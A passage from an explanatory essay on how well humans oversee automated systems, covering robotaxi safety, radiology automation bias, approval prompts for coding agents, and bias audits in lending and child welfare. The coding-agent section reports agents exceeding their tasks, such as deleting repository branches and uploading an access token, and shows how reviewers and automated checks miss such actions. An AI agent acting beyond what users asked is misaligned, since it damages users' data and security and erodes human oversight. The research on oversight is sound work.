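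Later counts are larger but harder to interpret. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes of Teslas with driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Without mileage figures, a rise in crashes may just mean more use. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company, argues from federal crash reports that crashes have risen faster than miles. Motorhead also notes that city driving, which is harder, grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's reports within a year. Tesla advertises nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers have. Such comparisons depend heavily on which roads are included. Cicchino cites a 2024 analysis by Noah Goodall, who adjusted for motorway driving and found that Tesla's crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than the company had reported.

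### Robotaxis with and without a monitor

Robotaxis seem to offer a more direct test, because some carry an employee who watches the car and others carry only passengers. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with monitors on board who could stop the car. Waymo's cars have no monitor. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

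Tesla has since moved away from monitors too. According to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the company began commercial service on 3 September 2026 with a few Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified them. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) relays a count of eight crashes in the first two months. That count can't be compared with Waymo's rate of injury crashes, because it doesn't account for distance driven and may include scraped bumpers as well as serious collisions.

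Even with perfect crash counts, comparing the companies wouldn't show how many crashes monitors prevent, because companies put monitors in cars they don't yet trust. Suppose an immature system would cause ten crashes per million miles without a monitor and five with one, while a mature system without a monitor causes one. The monitored cars then crash five times as often, even though monitoring halves their crash rate. The fleets also differ in size, sensors, cities and roads. A small fleet covers so few miles that two or three crashes can change its rate substantially. To isolate the monitor's effect, a company would have to assign monitors at random to cars with the same software on the same routes, or record every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it.

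Waymo's record shows that a car can be safe in most traffic without anyone on board to stop it. It also shows that people can intervene by restricting where the cars may drive. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* adds that Waymo cars had repeatedly entered work zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused all its US freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).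 California's restriction stays in place until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

No regulator could have braked for those three cars. But the fault recurred, and Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, so officials still had time to prevent the first serious accident of this kind. They needed days to act, and they withdrew permission for a whole class of roads instead of vetoing a single manoeuvre. When a fault repeats, reviewing near misses like this can prevent accidents that no person in the car would be quick enough to stop.

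### Stopping first and asking afterwards

Another way to meet the timing condition is to give the person more time. In remote assistance, a robotaxi that can't resolve a situation, such as a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through, slows down or stops and contacts a person in a control centre. She looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path, while the onboard software keeps controlling the car. If she takes 30 seconds, the passengers are delayed by that long. Software agents that pause for approval before they act give people more time in the same way.

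Bainbridge recommended that industrial processes shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. She contrasted these with cases like an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise because it can't simply stop. A robotaxi can stop fairly easily on a quiet street, but on a freeway, a car that halts in its lane endangers everyone behind it, so it needs to reach a hard shoulder or an exit before it can request help.

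A person who steers or brakes a moving car remotely has no more time to prevent an accident than a driver on board, and the delay of the video link uses up part of that time.

Remote assistance also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. If its software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that mistake won't make the car stop and request help. In Tempe, there was an early sign of trouble: Uber's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, starting 5.2 seconds before impact. If Uber had programmed the car to slow down whenever it couldn't settle on a classification, the car would probably have had time to stop. But it would also have made many needless stops, and Uber had suppressed braking to avoid exactly that problem.

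### When there is plenty of time

A radiologist reading a mammogram, by contrast, can look for as long as she likes before she sends her report. If lack of time were the main reason people miss a machine's errors, she should catch most of them.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment with 27 radiologists mentioned earlier. The radiologists assigned each of 50 mammograms to a standard category of suspicion and saw a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

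So the experts missed more than half of the cases in which their judgement was most needed, even though they had no time limit. They had the power to overrule the suggestion and the knowledge that comes from long practice, but they probably did not judge independently of the machine. Enough time is therefore necessary for a useful veto but not sufficient. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch the machine's errors might do better to have them record their own reading before they see the suggestion.

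The experiment doesn't show that AI support makes screening worse overall. It was a harsh test, because almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong. In a large Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists with AI support detected more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. People can do better on average with a machine's help even if they rarely catch its mistakes.

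## Do approval prompts stop AI agents from doing damage?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files and run commands on a computer. It works in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result before choosing the next one. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long had a default setting that showed the user each proposed command or file change and waited for the user to approve or reject it. The user could veto actions in real time without the time pressure that causes drivers to fail, because nothing happened until the user answered.

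The veto is mainly meant to prevent accidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists some from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Each was trying to complete its task but went further than the user wanted. Reviewing the finished code may not reveal this kind of damage. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code the agent delivers.

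An agent may ask for dozens or hundreds of approvals a day, nearly all for harmless commands. Many users start approving them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to escape the prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal what that is.

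### A test with planted commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. In the experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

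Anthropic ran the same commands through an automated check, a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

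Adding the testers to the check would also have helped little. They blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which is the positive covariance in Ghanem's formula.

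Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. These figures are weaker evidence of carelessness than they seem. If one command in a hundred is objectionable, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger. A more telling figure is that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

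Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers that month, and advertises that business customers who use it ship about 25% more code changes. The test also favoured the check in some ways. The testers had no data of their own to lose, and a developer might look more closely at a command that would wipe her own database. The planted commands were plainly dangerous, whereas real accidents often depend on what the user meant. The company gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, although a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

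Earlier figures from Anthropic partly fill this gap. A previous version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews every action carefully, though the later experiment suggests that few people do.

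Anthropic's field data suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and their choice may have depended on the work they were doing. The two rates are also comparable only if the safety systems flag the same kinds of session in both modes.

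People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who were asked to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and only about 6% of the actions the task required.

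Several differences probably explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command in a long run of good ones. Coding agents produce prompts much more like Anthropic's, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for those agents. The higher figure suggests that people can use a veto when the prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing.

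In another group of Yan's participants, a model screened the actions first and referred doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven cases of overreach, yet people approved them 46% of the time. Some people may have wanted what they approved, as a traveller might be glad of a lounge pass she hadn't asked for. But a screen that only refers actions to a person can't stop the harmful ones that the person approves. Anthropic's check instead blocks the action first, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user.

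### Do experienced users oversee better, or less?

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

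Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the work and intervening when something goes wrong. The news site The Decoder wrote in a heading about the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the data, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

Experienced users may interrupt more partly because those who have turned off approval prompts can't correct the agent by rejecting a step, so they have to interrupt it instead. If this were the whole explanation, and sessions with and without automatic approval had equally many turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. That difference is very large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons. One possible reason,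 which Anthropic mentions, is that they give the agent harder tasks.

Why users interrupt an agent matters more than how often they do it. In Anthropic's analysis, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some interrupted because they already had all the help they needed. Stopping a dangerous command isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have done so.

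In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, those who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions without close review when a prompt did appear, and they used no more safeguards to compensate. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't. The survey collected self-reports at one point in time, so it can't show how a given person changes with experience.

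Users who interrupt an agent, rather than approve each action before it runs, also have to react in time. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before she has read it. Experienced users may therefore be better at overseeing the direction of the work but worse at catching a single irreversible mistake. To measure this, researchers would have to plant dangerous commands in the sessions of new and experienced users and compare how many get through.

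### Looking without finding

People who approve prompts without checking them properly because they are busy might do better when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the on-screen checks but broke one of the stated requirements. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks didn't guarantee the code was correct.

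In 43 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, the programmer handed over the code with the defect still in it. In 34 of those 43, she rated her confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers went beyond the compulsory check, but often in ways that couldn't have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work might not. The programmers produced evidence of the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of these they didn't recognise what it meant.

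A visible failure made people more careful, perhaps only briefly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is only suggestive, but the pattern resembles the learned carelessness of people who watch reliable machines.

In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers more skilled in Python found more defects, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The researchers planted the defects themselves, and the share that programmers fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall miss rate is a poor guide to everyday code. The gap between programmers' confidence and their success probably applies more generally.

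Better displays might close that gap. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies in which researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington looked for a better display. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They used an agent that browses the web and leaves a trace, which is a record of its steps with screenshots. In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three got to the right figure.

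Reading every step was tiring, but summaries of the steps could mislead people. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the process, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, which may account for some of the difference.

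For the third study, the researchers built such a list into the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Participants found errors faster, but the share of answers they judged correctly rose only from 73% to 77%. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the plain trace. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that a clearer display can make overseers more confident without making them much more accurate.

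### What to put before a person

An agent's designers can ask a person to approve every step, a whole plan, or only the few actions that nobody can undo.

Approving every step gives a person the most chances to intervene, but usually the least information for each decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while other kinds of approval come with richer displays, such as plans and before-and-after comparisons of a changed file. Better prompts may help somewhat. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected before-and-after comparisons were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets, though those developers may just be more careful.

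Users can judge a plan. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode of Claude Code that shows users its plan, which they can edit and approve before the agent acts. The company says that users mostly want to judge strategy, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that they do read plans.

It is less certain whether people judge agents' plans well. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, with or without the chance to edit its plan and to check each step. Most participants trusted the flawed plans because they looked plausible. Editing improved one flawed plan but made all three correct plans worse on average. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so its error rates mean little today. But plausible mistakes probably don't get easier to spot as plans become more polished.

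Approving a plan also can't catch an error the agent makes while carrying it out. A user may approve the plan "remove outdated files", and the agent may still delete the wrong folder. In one task studied by He and colleagues, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among participants with the unedited plan, 6% got the right result without step-by-step checks and 23% got it with them. This was the only task in which checking the steps clearly helped.

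The remaining option is to interrupt the person only for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of the actions that agents take through its programming interface. Its testers blocked only 5% of dangerous commands after they had seen 50 prompts. If only irreversible actions triggered prompts, an agent would take over 6,000 actions before its user had seen that many. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, live or security-sensitive code.

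This option depends on sorting actions correctly, and a harmless-looking script can hide a deletion. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, and in a simulation it let through 14% of the tools that a user's rule should have blocked. Seeing fewer prompts also doesn't guarantee that people answer them better. Yan's participants who set their own rules in advance saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. The two groups saw somewhat different actions because the rules had already blocked some, but the group that set rules had a higher approval rate for each of the seven kinds of overreach.

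For coding agents, the evidence favours leaving routine steps to an automated check and having a person review the plan and the few irreversible actions. It also favours prompts that state an action's effect ("this deletes 2,000 customer records") instead of the command. Anthropic has an interest in fewer interruptions, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Nobody seems to have tested this mix of automated and human review against planted errors. Even Anthropic's fresh testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts won't be enough unless the prompts also make clear what is about to happen.

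## Can reviewers see discrimination one decision at a time?

A command that wipes a database is dangerous regardless of the agent's earlier actions, so a reviewer who understands the command can reject it without further evidence. A loan officer who checks a refusal for discrimination has a harder task, because most of the evidence is in other applicants' files.

Suppose a bank's tool refuses loans to 40% of women with a certain income and debt, and to 30% of men with the same income and debt. An officer reads the file of one woman whom the tool refused. A fair tool, which treated women like men, would still have refused 30% of women like this applicant, so her refusal is 4/3 times as likely from the biased tool as from a fair one. If the officer started with a 50% belief that the tool was biased, this refusal should raise it only to 57%.

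Even if the officer knew the tool was biased, she wouldn't know which refusals to overturn. Of every 100 such women, the tool refuses 40, while a fair tool would refuse 30. Ten refusals come from the bias, but the 40 files may not show which ten. If she overturned refusals at random, she would be right one time in four.

### Inaccurate outputs and unfair ones

Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to two kinds of error that an overseer has to detect, inaccuracy and unfairness. Inaccuracy is the simpler case because a prediction that a borrower will default is either right or wrong, and her file may contain clues, such as a payslip showing ten times the income the tool recorded. But many standards of fairness compare people. If the standard is that women and men with the same finances should have the same chance of a loan, a single file contains almost no evidence either way,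 so the loan officer's sensitivity to unfairness, *d′*, is close to zero.

At a *d′* of zero, the catch rate equals the false-alarm rate. An officer who flags 30% of refusals will catch about 30% of the unfair ones and wrongly flag about 30% of the fair ones. Flagging more refusals will not change the share of her flags that are correct.

One way around this is to define unfairness as a kind of inaccuracy. Gaube and colleagues use this definition in a hiring example, in which an AI system analyzes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. The system discriminates if it rates applicants below their actual suitability. In principle, a recruiter could find such an error in a single case, but rejected applicants never get to show how well they would have done the job.

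Even statistics don't settle whether a system discriminates if people disagree about what counts as fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that an employer may see the numbers and still judge its selection process fair. It also asks whether the employer's overseer, who has a duty under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act to protect fundamental rights, would have to follow the developer's idea of fairness.

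Some discrimination is visible in a single file. The stated reason for a refusal may be that the applicant is likely to take maternity leave, or the tool's explanation may show that it deducted points because the applicant is a woman. An officer can also change the applicant's sex in the file and run the tool again. If the score changes, the tool relies on sex directly. If it doesn't, the tool may still rely on a substitute for sex, such as a career break, that the officer left unchanged.

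### An experiment with the bias on screen

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested what overseers do when they can see that an AI system uses a protected trait. They ran the experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they could measure. As Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues explain in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, 528 people in Italy and Germany took this role. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes as a stand-in for a job. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back.

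The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "fair" kind predicted performance from age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Then 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. 460 of the professionals worked without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each trait, so "male" might get two pluses and "female" two minuses.

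Participants followed the two AIs equally often, but neither very closely. Even when the AI put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change the outcome. Without AI, participants favoured women over men and Germans over Italians with otherwise similar traits. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. Participants using the generic AI also chose Italians less often. Yet Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants rated the generic AI no less fair than the fair one.

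The evidence is stronger for nationality than for gender. In the full 2025 report, the AI's gender grades had only a marginal influence on choices, and the shift against women came mainly from male participants. One passage describes the generic AI as reducing gender discrimination, because participants preferred women without it and the AI counteracted that preference.

The fair AI gave nationality no weight, but German participants who used it remained biased against Italians. Participants had also said beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences still influenced their choices. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. But these preferences influenced people without AI about as much, so the fair AI didn't make this problem worse.

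One reason participants didn't resist the generic AI more may be that they had little to gain by resisting. Bankers who always followed it would have got back 120 units for every 100 they lent, compared with 115 if they had always followed the fair AI and 109 when they chose without AI. In interviews with 13 participants, the professionals generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They may have had the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, but not the fitting intentions.

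Participants also couldn't have noticed a bias in their own choices. If half of the 12 pairs had one man and one woman, each participant made only six choices between the sexes. Someone with no bias would still pick the same sex at least five times in about 22% of cases. The researchers found the shift by pooling more than 5,700 choices made with the generic AI, which is in effect a statistical audit.

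This was an online task with payments of a few euros, and no one's job or home depended on the outcome. A recruiter who meets the applicants and has to answer to a court might be more careful. But the task was also easier than real work in one respect, because participants were warned that the system discriminated, and few hiring tools come with such a warning. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people can spot hidden discrimination, but it shows that they may go along with discrimination they have been warned about.

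### Correcting wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better. They take calls that report possible neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. At the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and only a supervisor can decide otherwise.

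For more than a year, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. Workers were usually right to send investigators to these underscored families, since more than half of the visits led to a case being opened, compared with only 15% for the others.

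Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They corrected for these only partly, and only at the top of the scale. They still investigated 57% of the cases that the tool had wrongly put under the default, compared with 66% of all cases under it. The errors were also often small. Even so, the study shows that people can detect inaccurate outputs one at a time in real work with serious consequences, but not that they can detect unfair ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool made no significant difference to racial disparities.

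*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions about Black and white children with those of a hypothetical policy that investigates every child with a score of 15 or more. After the county supplied better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis. It found that the policy would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers who used the tool investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

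A smaller gap doesn't prove that workers saw the discrimination and corrected it. If they had tossed a coin for every family, there would have been no gap. The original figures from Cheng and colleagues suggest that the gap shrank partly because workers followed the tool only loosely. Of the children the tool alone would have selected for investigation, workers investigated about 69% of the Black children and 65% of the white children. Of the rest, they investigated 45% and 40%. So given the same recommendation, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child, perhaps because Black children had higher scores within each group.

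The workers had reasons for disagreeing with the tool, though. Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors, many of whom thought it overrated the risk in families with long records of contact with public services or the police. A blog post by the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes how one worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison record as irrelevant to the family's present situation. Black families tend to have more such records, so workers who discount them one family at a time will also narrow the racial gap.

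Most of the workers didn't set out to narrow the gap. Five caseworkers said they considered racial bias in who gets reported, but one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". Reviewers can therefore reduce an unfair pattern without seeing it, as long as the pattern consists of mistakes visible in individual files. This is an exception to the claim that a case-by-case veto is useless against allocative harm. But a veto wouldn't help with the bank's tool, whose unfair refusals look the same as its other refusals.

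It is less clear whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right more often than the workers. In the corrected analysis, the workers were right slightly more often, in 50.4% of cases against 48.4% for the tool alone. Stapleton and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about which is more accurate.

### What the workers knew

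The Allegheny workers had information the tool didn't use, such as what the caller had said. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker review a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended no investigation, but the caseworker wanted one because the allegation was serious and someone had reported the same thing before. In another case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family whose child was already in custody, and the caseworker saw no point in investigating.

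Workers could also look at the county's records directly, which stayed correct when the fault fed wrong values into the tool. When they were unsure, they asked a colleague at the next desk. They had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

The researchers in the European experiment deliberately gave participants the same traits that the generic AI used, so participants had no facts of their own with which to correct it. Without AI, they chose no better than chance. An overseer in that position has no good way to tell when to disagree with the AI.

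The comparison suggests that a bank that wants its officers to catch errors should give them evidence its tool doesn't use, such as a conversation with the applicant. This should help with inaccurate scores and any unfairness those scores cause.

### When the tool corrects the people

Allegheny County never let the tool decide alone, so the 17.9-point gap is hypothetical. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares workers' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, nearly all about neglect rather than abuse. Before the tool, workers were 10.9 points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points.

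The reduction was largest, at 6 points, among reports with the highest scores, where investigation had become the default. In this comparison, the tool reduced the bias of the workers who were supposed to oversee it, and they also differed less from each other in how they treated Black and white families.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The overall gap later widened again, although the reduction lasted for the highest scores. In the shorter period that Stapleton and colleagues studied, the gap fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points when the tool came into use. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in its success.

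These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues. People using the tool can have a smaller gap than either the tool or people alone, because people and the tool partly offset each other's errors.

In a field experiment reported in *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills gave child-welfare workers access to a risk score at random and found that it reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that without a score, workers may judge a Black child by a stereotype, whereas a low score prompts them to think of other low-risk children. If so, the score provided some of the comparison with other cases that a single file lacks. The evidence on race is limited, however, because only 4% of the children in contact with the agency were Black, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

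### Following advice selectively

People with a veto can also make a disparity worse by accepting a machine's advice when it agrees with what they already believe about a group and rejecting it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. It differs from automation bias because people who do it may override the machine often, but mostly in one direction.

The European experiment gives this idea only weak support. Men moved further than women towards the generic AI's preference for men, as one would expect if people follow advice that suits them. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. But if this effect were strong, participants' own preferences should have influenced their choices more with the generic AI than without it, and they didn't. The full report is inconsistent about whether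 Germans or Italians moved further.

Evidence from bail hearings in Kentucky is more worrying. Judges there see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether a defendant must pay bail to go free until trial. A 2019 study by Alex Albright, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that judges overrode the tool more often for Black than for white defendants with low or moderate scores. According to Cheng and colleagues, racial disparities were larger in the judges' decisions with the tool than in their earlier decisions or in the tool's recommendations.

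It isn't clear why people and a tool together did better than either alone in Allegheny but worse in Kentucky. Allegheny's rule that a supervisor must approve overrides at the highest scores may have helped, and so may the habit of discussing difficult cases with colleagues.

A judge can usually give a plausible reason for a single override, such as a missed court date, so reading that case won't show whether she is harder on Black defendants. Finding that out requires counting her overrides by race. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the European experiment, recommends monitoring the decisions people make with AI and giving them data on their own performance and possible biases. An organisation that tests only its tool for bias would miss any bias its overseers add.

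## What can a statistical audit find, and what does it miss?

Counting a judge's overrides by race is a simple statistical audit. A full audit also tests whether chance could explain a difference and looks for its cause.

### How an audit works

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to decide which applicants get an interview, and an auditor wants to know whether women are at a disadvantage.

An auditor of a hiring tool first chooses which decision to examine, which groups to compare and what to measure. If recruiters can overrule the tool, she should count the final invitations as well as the tool's recommendations. She could compare women with men, or smaller groups such as Black women and white men. She could measure the share of all applicants in each group who get an interview, or the share of well-qualified applicants who do.

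She then gathers the records. Say 1,000 men and 1,000 women applied, and the tool selected 300 of the men and 240 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%. She then computes the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For women, it is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80.

US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This tool just passes, but it would have failed if it had selected one fewer woman. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination.

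The auditor next tests whether chance could explain the difference. She divides the gap by the amount of random variation she would expect if the tool treated both groups alike:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *p* is the overall rate (27%), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. This gives a *z* of about 3.0. By convention, statisticians call a difference significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which chance alone would produce 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about one audit in 400.

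A significant gap doesn't show that the tool is unfair, or why it selects fewer women. The auditor can compare women and men with similar qualifications, change one input at a time, and check what the developer trained the tool to predict. If she finds that the tool lowers people's scores for career breaks, the employer can remove that input and retrain the tool. She then has to repeat the audit, because another input, such as the number of years in the last job, may carry much of the same information.

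### How many people an audit needs

With only 100 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.80, but *z* falls to about 0.96. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about a third of such audits, so the auditor couldn't conclude much from the gap.

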